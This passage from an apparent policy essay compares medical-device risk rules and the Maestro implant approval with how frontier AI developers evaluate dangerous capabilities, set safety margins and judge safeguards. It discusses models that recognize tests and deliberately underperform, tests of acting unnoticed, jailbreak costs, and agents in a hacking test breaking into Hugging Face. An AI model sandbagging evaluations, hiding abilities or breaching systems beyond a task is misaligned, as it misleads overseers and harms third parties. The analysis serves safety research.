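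The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a model tries each of six tasks ten times, the 60 attempts may provide little more information than six would, because a model that lacks the skill for a task will fail it all ten times. Six failures are consistent with a success rate as high as 39% on tasks of this kind.

Real test sets are often small. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, solved none of 13 new hacking challenges from start to finish, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). If these 13 are a fair sample, the model might still be able to solve about one in five such challenges. Google did not rely on this result alone.

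Evaluators also have to decide how to count unclear results. Suppose that in four of the 60 attempts the test software crashed before the model finished. If the evaluators drop these attempts, the remaining 56 failures cannot rule out a success rate as high as 5.2%. If they count the crashes as successes, that upper limit rises to about 15%. The valve standard takes the stricter approach, requiring makers to count unexplained deaths against the valve, along with deaths from heart failure whose cause nobody can determine. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that a high share of deaths from unknown causes is a serious concern in itself. Under a similar rule, AI evaluators would have a strong incentive to fix their software and rerun the crashed attempts.

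### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Evaluators rule a capability in by showing that the model has it, and rule it out by showing with stated confidence that the model is below the threshold. A wide range of results show neither, and reports often describe them as "no significant difference".

In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices work with a model and 100 without it, and the developer has decided beforehand that an uplift of ten percentage points would be dangerous. Fifteen people succeed with the model and ten without it. This five-point uplift is not statistically significant, since chance alone would often produce a difference this large. Yet the data are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true uplift of up to 12.7 points. The trial has therefore neither shown that the model helps nor ruled out a dangerous uplift. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was inconclusive in the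 same way.

Now suppose the trial has 400 people in each group and the same success rates as before. The five-point uplift is now statistically significant, so the model does help. But the highest plausible uplift falls to 8.8 points, which is below the danger level. A release decision depends on this comparison with a limit set in advance, because statistical significance shows only that there is some uplift, not whether it is dangerous.

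What happens after the smaller trial depends on the burden of proof. A developer that releases a model unless tests show it to be dangerous would release this one, while a developer that adds safeguards unless tests show the model to be below the threshold would add them from the same data.

The burden of proof also affects whether a developer benefits from small trials. A developer that must act only on significant evidence of danger does, because small trials rarely produce such evidence. Under the 1994 valve rule, small studies put the maker at a disadvantage. With 400 valve-years instead of 800, a valve with a criterion of 1.2% could have at most four complications to pass, and an average valve would fail more than half the time. The trial in *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis* applied this older kind of test with a minimum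 of 400 valve-years, so its sponsor had a reason to follow patients beyond that minimum.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss small gains that accumulate. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro showed no statistically significant change on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, and no significant uplift over earlier models in manipulating people. Such findings are useful, but they can leave a gradual rise undetected. If five models in a row each improve by three points, and the test can detect only a gain of six, none of the comparisons will show a significant change, even though the last model is 15 points better than the original. Developers can avoid this by also comparing every model with a fixed limit.

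If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached one of its critical capability levels, it labels the model as possibly having reached that level and applies safeguards accordingly. Anthropic's policy had a similar rule until February 2026.

Critics can fairly object that nobody can prove a complete absence of danger, and that a strict enough standard would stop every model. How much this matters depends on what happens when a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability. If the developer only has to filter biology questions, wrongly failing a harmless model annoys some scientists and costs the developer some money. Halting development over the same mistake would be far more expensive, and the prospect of a halt gives staff a reason not to find that a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic said of its old policy. A strict burden of proof is therefore easier to keep when failing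 to meet it leads first to extra safeguards.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

A larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. The FDA warns that it will not necessarily correct bias or a poor choice of what to measure. If an evaluation uses the wrong task, or the model performs below its ability, even ten thousand attempts will produce a score that is precise but wrong.

Weak elicitation is the most familiar example in AI. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better instructions, tools or repeated attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included letting the model reason in writing before it answers and "best-of-N", in which the model tries several times and the evaluator keeps the best result. Anthropic considered it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

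The way a test is set up can have a large effect on the score. A model that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time. An evaluator who allowed one attempt would report 10%, with a narrow confidence interval if the sample was big enough, and would understate the success rate of an attacker who made ten. The evaluator could not have found this error with a statistical formula, because it came from the test's setup. Attackers also have months after release to improve their methods, whereas evaluators may have only days before it.

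Saturation also hides differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of an older set of 12 hard hacking challenges. A much stronger model could solve at most one more, so this set can no longer measure progress. The 13 newer challenges have the opposite problem, because a model that narrowly fails all of them gets the same zero as one that can't even start on them. The two sets show that Gemini 3 Pro's ability falls between their levels of difficulty, but not how close it is to solving the newer challenges.

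Saturation also removes the easiest way to rule out a capability. Google treats multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry as tests of knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a high score proves little, even though a low one is reassuring. Once models answer most questions correctly, the developer has to rely on expert judgment or trials with people, which are slower or more subjective.

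Contamination usually pushes the score up. If the test questions and their answers were in the training data, the model may reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this tends to cause a false alarm. Contamination becomes dangerous if the developer gets used to blaming it for high scores and dismisses one that reflects a real capability.

A model can also recognize that it is in a test, for example because the files on the test computer look artificial or no real user would set such a task. If it then refuses or deliberately performs badly, the score will be too low. More attempts won't help, because the model can behave the same way every time. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, or train a copy of the model to do its best on the task and see whether the score rises sharply.

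Google tests for the abilities a model would need to hide what it can do. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 challenges on situational awareness, which concern how well a model understands its own circumstances, and one of four on acting without being noticed. With only four challenges, the second result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 75%. A low score on these tests is some reassurance about the other tests as well, although a model good enough at hiding its abilities could fail these on purpose too.

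Developers sometimes test a different version from the one they release. Google ran its full weapons evaluations on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and made limited checks on the final one, which it judged not materially more capable. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a previous model. The FDA is stricter about devices, and says pooled studies should involve only the version the company wants to sell. AI developers would find that rule hard to follow, because a trial with people can take longer than the time between model releases. They can still treat a result from an older model as a lower bound on what the new one can do, and widen the margin to match.

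### Safety margins

The safety margin in the 1994 valve rule only had to allow for chance error. As the EU's Code of Practice recognizes, an AI developer's margin also has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, and for the gains its models will make before the next test.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The sampling error is about eight points at the 95% level. From experience with earlier models, the developer expects users to score seven points higher with the model than its own testers did. It also expects scores to rise by five points before it tests again in three months. These add up to 20 points, so the developer should act when the model scores 40%. The last two amounts can't be expected to cancel out, because both mean the model can do more than its measured score shows. The numbers are invented,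 but a developer that set out its margin this way would let outsiders dispute each part.

Anthropic's 2023 policy instead used a single figure, a sixfold buffer. A model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even if the company scaled up training by a factor of six. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area, which it did not name, had not been explicitly designed to establish this buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities grew smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

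A small calculation shows why the promise was hard to keep. Sixfold scaling is about 2.6 doublings. If a model scores 20% and gains 10 points with each doubling, it reaches 46%, below a danger level of 50%. If it gains 12 points, it reaches 51%, above that level. The developer would have to know the rate of improvement to within two points per doubling and assume that the ability doesn't appear suddenly. For a test on which the model scores zero, there is no rate of improvement to measure.

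The same update lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation, and it extended the interval so that they would not have to rush. The change probably made each test better, but it also doubled the period of growth that a margin has to cover, just as the company gave up its fixed margin. In the example above, the allowance for growth would rise from five points to ten.

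Google now relies on early-warning tests. When a model passes an alert threshold, staff examine whether it has reached the critical level itself, allowing for uncertainty in that judgment, including the limits of their tests and of their assumptions about attackers. The margin therefore comes partly from the alert threshold and partly from expert judgment. This approach is more flexible than a fixed multiple and can take in evidence that no formula covers, but outsiders have more trouble checking whether the company has quietly narrowed the margin.

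Google's results show two ways an alert can lose its value. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all crossed the alert threshold for hacking, and each time Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. An alert that every new model sets off doesn't help distinguish between models, so the decision depends on the closer examination. For weapons, Deep Think crossed the alert threshold and the later Gemini 3 Pro did not. Between those two results, Google revised its framework, which it said was to reflect real-world harm more accurately. The revision may well be an improvement, but the two results are no longer comparable. A device maker would have to record and justify such a change.

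Anthropic has found another way to act before a test settles the question. Its old policy required a written case on the risks of sabotage by its models once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it committed to writing such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they had crossed the threshold. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so that it would not have to rely solely on its increasingly subjective finding that the model was below the threshold. Comparing a model with an earlier one is easier than judging whether it has crossed the threshold, and a mistake in that judgment no longer determines whether anyone examines the risk.

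## Safeguards and the risk left after them

A developer can release a model that scores above a threshold if its safeguards are good enough to keep the dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. Medical device makers judge the risk left after safeguards by the same criteria as the initial risk, and consider the device's benefits only when no further safeguard is practicable.

### The order of safeguards

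ISO ranks safeguards by how well they generally work, and makers should consider that order when choosing them. Inherently safe design comes first because it removes the hazard or makes the harm less likely or less severe. For example, a hand-operated pump cannot give anyone an electric shock. Next come protective measures, which leave the hazard in place but block its path to the patient or sound an alarm. Warnings, instructions and training come last.

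A software fault in a ventilator could raise the air pressure enough to injure a patient's lungs. The maker can fit a blower too weak to reach that pressure, add a valve that releases the excess, or instruct hospitals to use only the hose it supplies. The weak blower protects the patient whatever the software does. The valve helps only if it opens at the right moment, and the instruction helps only if someone follows it.

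AI developers have a similar range of options. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) covers filtering the training data, further training after the initial training, monitoring users and controlling access. Filtering the training data is the closest to safe design, because a model that never learns a dangerous subject can reveal little about it. Monitoring, access limits and filters that block harmful requests and answers are protective measures, and a usage policy counts as a warning.

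Training a model to refuse certain requests is harder to classify. GovAI groups it with data filtering, since both change the model itself. By ISO's logic, however, refusal training is a protective measure, because the model keeps the ability to fulfill those requests and an attacker may find a way to use it.

Usage policies are an even weaker safeguard for AI than warnings are for medical devices. A warning on a pump works because the nurse wants the patient to live, but someone planning to misuse a model has no reason to obey its usage policy. The policy gives the developer grounds for closing accounts, but it should barely lower an estimate of the risk from deliberate misuse.

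Safe design is sometimes impossible. X-ray equipment always gives off stray radiation, so its makers rely on lead shields and aprons. Hacking ability is similar, since defenders need the same skill as attackers. For this kind of risk, developers depend mostly on protective measures.

### Two checks on every safeguard

ISO requires makers to verify that each safeguard is in place and, separately, that it works. The design documents show that every pump has a clamp, and bench tests show whether the clamp shuts. The engineers assumed that it fails one time in 40. It would take about 120 tests without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that it fails no more often than that. Warnings need both checks too, and the maker can test whether they work by watching people use the device.

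The same two checks for AI safeguards could look like this:

| Safeguard | Evidence that it is in place | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | An audit of the data | The finished model fails dangerous-capability tests, even after testers try to restore the ability |
| Refusal training and filters | Proof that every route to the model has them | Skilled testers with a stated budget cannot get past them |
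| Access limits | Records of how staff checked each user | Testers posing as unsuitable customers cannot get an account |
| Usage rules | Customers have accepted them | Honest customers follow them |

A safeguard can pass the check of whether it works but fail the check of whether it is in place. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in.

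Access limits can also fail when a developer cannot tell which users they apply to. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* recounts that when the US government barred foreign citizens from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models in June, Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not tell which users were US citizens.

Filters are easy to install, but it is hard to prove that they work. The time or money a skilled attacker needs to get past a filter is a better measure than the share of harmful requests it blocks, because attackers can try again. If a filter stops 99% of attempts at random, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A technique for getting past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request.

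The best safeguards have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break the newer one's safeguards against biological misuse. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. The institute still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and several hours is not long for a determined group.

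Safeguards also differ widely between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI ran the same tests on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and in Grok's weakest subject an attacker would have needed only $24.

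The price of an attack is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because a developer can compare it with the budgets of the attackers in its threat model. A cost of $14,000 would deter most lone offenders but not a gang that expects a large ransom. The figure also depends on the testers, since someone with a better idea might have broken the two stronger models for less.

### When a safeguard creates a risk

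Makers must also check whether a safeguard has introduced a new risk or made an old one worse. ISO gives the example of a simplified control panel that prevents one kind of mistake but leaves the user less able to step in during an emergency. Another is a software change that fixes one problem and accidentally disables a safeguard elsewhere in the program. One way to find such effects is to repeat the risk analysis with all the safeguards included.

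The main side effect of AI filters is blocking legitimate work. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also flags 0.5% of the rest. Each day the filter stops 99 dangerous requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 is correct. Staff who review these flags may start to dismiss them, like nurses who ignore a pump alarm that sounds too often.

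Fried reports that, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned that the safeguards may wrongly slow, pause or stop a task, including long-running work unrelated to hacking. OpenAI also acknowledged that limiting the model's hacking abilities would prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems. If a hospital finds a flaw in its network too late because of this limit, the safeguard has helped cause the resulting harm.

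Cost is a less direct problem: a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to weaken an expensive safeguard later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. The estimate of residual risk should therefore apply only while the monitoring runs as tested.

### Judging the remaining risks together

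After dealing with each risk separately, a device maker still has to judge the overall residual risk. Adding up different harms doesn't give a meaningful total, but ISO notes that when a single harm has several causes, a maker can combine the probabilities of that harm arising from each one. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a harm back to its possible causes, helps with this.

Suppose that, with the clamp fitted, uncontrolled flow from the morphine pump kills five patients in ten million infusions. Dose-entry mistakes kill another eight, and worn valves seven. Each risk is below one death per million infusions, so under the earlier matrix the maker only has to investigate it. Together they kill two patients per million infusions, and a single risk of that size would be unacceptable.

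Safeguards also need testing in combination. BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* points to the case where one safeguard controls two independent risks, so its failure exposes patients to both. ISO adds that too many warnings can make each one less effective, and that makers should take extra care where they have accepted more risk to one person, such as the nurse, to protect another, such as the patient. The final judgment belongs to people who know how the device is used and have the authority to decide.

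Shared safeguards are normal in AI. If separate filters for biology and hacking each have an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, both fail in 1% of years. If one filter with the same failure rate covers both subjects, protection against both fails in 10% of years. A universal jailbreak is an example of such a shared failure. A developer that approves the biology and hacking risks in separate reviews can miss this possibility, because each set of reviewers counts the same filter as protection without checking what else depends on it.

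Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets conditions for accepting each kind of risk but lists no step for judging all the risks together. A developer could add one without inventing a common unit of harm. It could list the safeguards each risk depends on, assume that the one shared by the most risks fails, and ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

After this judgment, device makers tell users about any significant residual risks. BSI distinguishes this disclosure from warnings, which are safeguards that tell users what to do. Disclosure describes a risk that remains, such as reddened skin after radiation therapy, so that doctors and patients can choose another treatment. OpenAI's notice about wrongly flagged tasks does the same for Astra's customers. But the victims of a misused model are often not its customers, so they can't avoid the risk by choosing another product.

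### Graded release

Restricted access and internal use work as safeguards, because they limit who can reach an ability. The ransomware example from earlier shows how the choice of release changes the estimate. In its middle case, 10,000 attacks a year and an uplift of one percentage point produced 100 extra successes, each doing $200,000 of damage. That assumed every attacker could use the model. If only a share *s* of them can, the number of extra successes is

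*sN*(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

The shares in this table are invented.

| Release | Share of attackers who can use the ability | Extra successes a year | Extra damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, without safeguards | 100% | 100 | $20 million |
| Public, with filters | 20% | 20 | $4 million |
| Vetted users only | 1% | 1 | $200,000 |
| Internal use only | 0.1% | 0.1 | $20,000 |

The share for vetted users allows for stolen accounts and mistakes in vetting, and the share for internal use allows for theft of the weights. A company with a limit of $5 million could release the model to the public with filters, as long as fewer than a quarter of attackers got past them. With a limit of $1 million, it would have to restrict access to vetted users.

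The order of the rows can change with the type of risk, since restricting a model to internal use does little to reduce the risk of automated AI research or sabotage. Google requires a finding of acceptable residual risk before high-risk internal use of models that reach a critical level for AI research, but not before internal use when the danger is misuse by outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also sets different safeguards for each stage. OpenAI isolates models during research, monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protection against misuse at scale when outsiders use them.

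A developer can also give users different levels of access to a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. Astra has a version for general release, while a small group of testers gets the strongest hacking features.

Starting with a small group lets the developer see how its safeguards hold up before many people can attack them. Google lets staff skip the full capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance body finds the residual risk acceptable. But a company could widen access in small steps without ever making a new estimate of that risk. Each row of the table needs its own estimate, because a filter that a few hundred vetted users never broke has not been tested against the attackers who arrive with a public release.

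### Safety cases

A safety case is an explanation of how separate pieces of evidence, such as test results for a filter, a list of vetted users and an estimate of the number of attackers, together support releasing a model. Without that explanation, the evidence isn't a reason to release it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases. The FDA's 2014 guidance recommends them for infusion pumps.

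A safety case for the ransomware example would begin with the claim that a public release with filters adds less than $5 million of damage a year. To support it, the developer would have to show that:

- attackers make no more than about 10,000 attempts a year,
- the model raises their success rate by no more than one percentage point,
- the average success does no more than $200,000 of damage,
- every route to the model passes through the filter, and
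- fewer than a quarter of attackers can get past it.

The evidence for the last point might be a test by outside experts. A reviewer who thinks the experts had too little time can dispute that point and see that the main claim depends on it. Such a gap is much harder to find in a report that only lists test results.

Google requires an approved safety case before the general release of a model at a critical capability level. Its staff may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether competitors' models offer the same ability with weaker protection. But Google does not say what level of risk is acceptable, so even people who write and review a case carefully have no fixed standard for rejecting it.

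*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended this to training, arguing that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to staff use or from staff use to release.

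A safety case can also mislead. The people who write it work for a company that wants to release the model, so they are likely to look harder for supporting evidence than for flaws. A long, orderly document can make weak evidence look stronger. Giving an independent reviewer access to the underlying tests would reduce this problem, and so would requiring the writers to state what finding would make them withdraw the case.

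### Why the estimate needs an expiry date

A safety case that relies on filters can go out of date quickly, because attackers study filters and share what they find. Pump clamps also wear out, but at a rate engineers can measure, and patients don't study them for weaknesses. Fable 5 became publicly available on June 9, 2026, and the US government restricted it three days later because of a jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on July 1 after addressing the problem.

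The measured capability of a fixed model also changes, but more slowly. Developers and users build scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools or divide up a task. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of software tasks by almost 40%, though this gain has since shrunk. A capability result therefore tends to become too low over months. A safety margin can allow for part of that error, but it helps much less when a filter stops working overnight.

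Safeguards can also get stronger again. Fable 5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks in the results published four weeks after its return. The institute's 40-fold difference between two models close together in time shows that developers have learned to build better safeguards, but a single model's safeguards may still weaken with time. Both results suggest that developers can update an estimate of residual risk if they keep repairing and retesting the safeguards.

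The ransomware example shows how a developer might choose the date. Suppose 20% of attackers can get past the filter at release, and the share rises by one percentage point a month as they trade advice. The share would reach the 25% limit after five months. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each month that someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The chance that nobody publishes one within five months is only 59%. A developer that wants to be at least 80% sure that no universal jailbreak has been published would have to retest the filter after two months.

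ISO has device makers re-evaluate a residual risk when new information suggests that it has changed, but sets no date for doing so. Google likewise provides for updating safety cases after incidents and other findings. Waiting for new information suits medical devices because an injury to a patient usually leads to a complaint or a report. An attacker who finds a jailbreak, however, has good reason to keep it secret, so an AI developer that waits for reports may keep relying on a broken filter. The developer therefore needs to re-evaluate the risk on fixed dates as well as after reported failures.

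A developer can renew safeguards only while it controls the model. Google notes that once the weights are public, people may be able to remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore estimate the residual risk as though its filters and refusal training had already failed.

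## Weighing benefits against the risk that remains

A risk may stay above a company's limit even after its engineers have added every safeguard they can. The company can then argue that the product does enough good to justify releasing it. Device makers may use this argument only under set conditions, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to use it.

### When benefit can excuse a risk

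Clause 7.4 of ISO 14971 applies when a residual risk fails the criteria in the maker's plan and further safeguards are not practicable. The maker may then gather data and published studies to find out whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. If the evidence does not support that conclusion, the risk remains unacceptable unless the maker changes the device or narrows its intended use.

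Because a maker has to add safeguards before weighing benefits against the remaining risk, it can't use a large benefit to excuse a fault it could repair. Relief from severe pain might outweigh a fairly high risk, but it doesn't justify leaving a workable clamp out of a morphine pump. The EU's duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" is even stricter.

ISO also counts only good effects on someone's health, patient care or public health as benefits. A maker can't count its own revenue, or argue that profits from this pump will pay for a safer one.

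The size of a benefit depends on the alternatives. Suppose no clamp would fit, and the morphine pump went on killing two patients in every 100,000 infusions. If nurses who give morphine by hand make mistakes that kill five in 100,000 (an invented figure), the maker can argue for selling the pump because fewer patients will die in hospitals that adopt it. If a competitor already sells a pump that kills one in a million, that argument fails, because patients can get the same relief at a twentieth of the risk.

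### How the FDA weighs benefit and risk

The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the FDA makes its own decision. Under the agency's template for approval summaries, a device's probable benefits must outweigh its probable risks for the use on the label, and there must be reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

The FDA explains its reasoning in *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019). Reviewers consider the type and size of the benefits, how likely a patient is to experience them and how long they last, according to FDAnews' report on an earlier version, *FDA Explains Use of Risk-Benefit Factors, Patient Preference in Device Approvals* (2016). They ask similar questions about risks. Their worksheet also covers alternative treatments, patients' tolerance for risk and the value patients place on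 treatment, according to Infection Control Today. The worksheet has no formula for combining the answers.

An AI developer could complete much of this worksheet for a model that finds software flaws. The benefit is that defenders repair their systems sooner, and its size depends on how many flaws they repair and how serious those flaws are. The main alternative is an older model. The entry on patients' tolerance for risk would be harder to complete, because many of the people at risk are not the developer's customers.

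Under a separate August 2019 guidance on uncertainty, the FDA may accept weaker evidence when the probable benefit is large, when patients have few alternatives, or when a bigger study before sale isn't feasible. The agency also considers what patients think of the uncertainty and whether the maker can resolve it after sale. An implant for a fatal disease with no treatment can therefore reach patients on weaker evidence than a device for a mild complaint that other devices already treat.

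### The Maestro trial

The FDA's factors leave a lot of room for judgment, as its January 2015 approval of a surgically implanted weight-loss device shows. EnteroMedics designed the device, the Maestro Rechargeable System, to reduce hunger. Its electrical pulses block signals along the vagus nerve, which connects the stomach and the brain.

An earlier version had failed in a trial of 294 people. Those with a working implant lost 12.1% of their excess weight in a year and those with an inactive one lost 12.0%, according to the FDA's evidence summary in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*. EnteroMedics suggested that patients had not used the device enough, because they had to wear an external power coil for several hours a day. The new version had a rechargeable battery inside the implant.

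The second trial, ReCharge, randomly assigned 239 people at ten sites in the US and Australia, 162 to a working Maestro and 77 to a sham. Surgeons implanted devices in 233 of them. The sham devices were also implanted, but they delivered no current and had no leads to the nerve. Participants did not know which device they had, and all received counselling on diet and exercise. The researchers measured excess weight, meaning the weight above what a person would have at a body mass index (BMI) of 25.

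| Target set before the trial | Result at 12 months | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The Maestro group loses more of its excess weight than the sham group, by a margin of 10 percentage points | 24.4% against 15.9%, a gap of 8.5 points (95% interval 3.1 to 13.9) | No |
| At least 55% of the Maestro group lose 20% or more of their excess weight | 52.5% | No |
| At least 45% of the Maestro group lose 25% or more | 38.3% | No |
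| Fewer than 15% of the Maestro group have a serious adverse event from the device, its implantation or the therapy | 3.7% (95% interval 1.4% to 7.9%) | Yes |

The 10-point target was stricter than it looks because the whole confidence interval had to lie above 10 points. With an interval as wide as this one, the observed gap would have had to exceed about 15.4 points. The actual gap was 8.5 points, or just under 4 kg for someone with 44 kg of excess weight, roughly the trial's average.

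By 18 months the gap had widened to 13.5 points, mostly because the sham group regained weight. *Sustained Weight Loss with Vagal Nerve Blockade but Not with Sham* reports that most of this regain happened before participants learned which device they had. But the interval, from 5.7 to 21.3 points, still included values below 10, and the FDA's summary had follow-up data for only 72% of the Maestro group and 55% of the sham group.

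### The votes, the survey and the approval

On June 17, 2014, an FDA advisory panel of nine outside experts considered the Maestro device. The panel voted 8 to 1 that it was safe and 5 to 4 that there was not reasonable assurance it was effective. It then voted 6 to 2, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks (EnteroMedics, 2014).

Karen Woods, a gastroenterologist who voted yes on the last question, said the company had shown effectiveness, "just not particularly meeting the exact criteria they created for the study". Both members who voted no on that question cited the missed targets, according to MDedge's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity*. Panel members also worried that the trial included few men, that the nerve might be damaged after surgeons remove the leads, and that there was no long-term data on a device that might stay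 in the body for life.

The FDA also had a survey of patients, which it had run with the research institute RTI. It had planned the survey by January 2012, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Obesity Devices* (2012), before ReCharge produced its 12-month results, so those results did not prompt it. The survey asked 540 adults with obesity to choose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks. From their choices, the researchers calculated the highest risk of death that people would accept for a given weight loss, and the smallest weight loss that would make a given risk worthwhile. In an example from RTI International's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision*, a patient facing a 0.01% risk of death would want to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years.

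Maestro's results fell short of that example. At 18 months, patients with the device had lost 8.8% of their body weight, compared with 3.8% in the sham group, and there were no five-year data. The true risk of death may have been below 0.01%, in which case patients would have accepted a smaller weight loss. The ReCharge trial was too small to establish a risk that low. Nobody in the trial died, but zero deaths among 157 patients with working implants is compatible with a death rate of nearly 2%.

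The FDA approved Maestro on January 14, 2015. In its announcement, reprinted by ENEWSPF (2015), the agency acknowledged that the trial had missed its original target. It cited the trial data, the panel's view and the survey, and said the survey showed that a group of patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. RTI International's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* concedes that nobody outside the agency can tell how much the survey influenced the decision.

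The FDA approved the device with conditions. EnteroMedics had proposed no upper limit on BMI, according to an FDA briefing document (2014), but the agency set the limit at 45, as in the trial. Patients with a BMI below 40 also needed an obesity-related condition, and all patients must already have failed a supervised weight programme. The company had to follow at least 100 patients for five years. That study could reveal late complications, but ReCharge could no longer compare the device with a sham. *Two-Year Outcomes of Vagal Nerve Blocking (vBloc) for the Treatment of Obesity* notes that the sham participants switched to active treatment or left the trial after 18 months.

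### Sound judgment or a target that did not bind?

A defender of the approval would argue that the 10-point target marked a clinically meaningful difference, but that patients can still benefit from a result just below it. Maestro did better than the sham, and its rate of serious adverse events was well under the limit. Gastric bypass surgery works better but can cause bleeding, infection and perforation, so some patients had reason to want a milder option. The FDA heard the objections in public, restricted the device to people like those in the trial and ordered more research.

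A critic would answer that the trial missed every effectiveness target, after an earlier trial had found no benefit. Most of the panel doubted that the device was effective, and effectiveness is a separate condition of approval. Blood pressure, cholesterol and similar measures did not improve significantly more with Maestro than with the sham. The 18-month result and the survey may have been good evidence, but neither was one of the targets the company had agreed to meet.

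The split vote was not unusual. In 2013 another panel voted 7 to 4 that a heart failure monitor lacked reasonable assurance of effectiveness, then 6 to 4 that its benefits outweighed its risks (McCarty, 2013, *FDA advisory committee*). Citeline's *Another Advisory Panel For Watchman Yields Another Mixed Result* describes the same pattern for a heart implant meant to prevent strokes.

The critic is right that missing the target did not prevent approval. The approval was still defensible, but most of the reasons would not apply if an AI developer made a similar exception. Maestro missed its targets for benefit but met its limit on harm, and patients could decline the implant or have it removed. The FDA, not EnteroMedics, made the exception. A developer that exempted its own model from a safety limit would be making a more dangerous exception with less supervision.

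An AI developer could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how benefits will affect its risk limit. Informa Pharma Intelligence describes an FDA proposal to do this for obesity devices, under which riskier devices would have to meet higher targets for weight loss. A developer might similarly accept up to $5 million of expected damage a year, require outside approval and evidence of specific benefits between $5 million and $10 million, and refuse to release above $10 million, however large the benefits. It would still need judgment in the middle range.

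### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a similar weighing in the company's Risk Reports. Staff analyse the risk left after safeguards for each threat and then assess the overall risk. The company must say whether it believes the benefits justify these risks and, if so, why. As under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

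This rule is looser than clause 7.4. Anthropic can rely on benefits without first showing that further safeguards are impracticable, and the policy sets no standard of evidence for those benefits. The policy also doesn't require a new determination for each release. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between periodic reports, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but it has to account for benefits only in the periodic reports.

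The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that companies always weigh risks against benefits in the end, but sees the rule as another step towards not letting risks stop a release. But when a company weighs benefits privately, outsiders have nothing to dispute. If Anthropic writes that a model will speed up medical research, readers can ask which research, by how much, and whether an older model would be enough.

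Anthropic must explain more if it considers the industry-wide risk from AI high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It then has to:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors,
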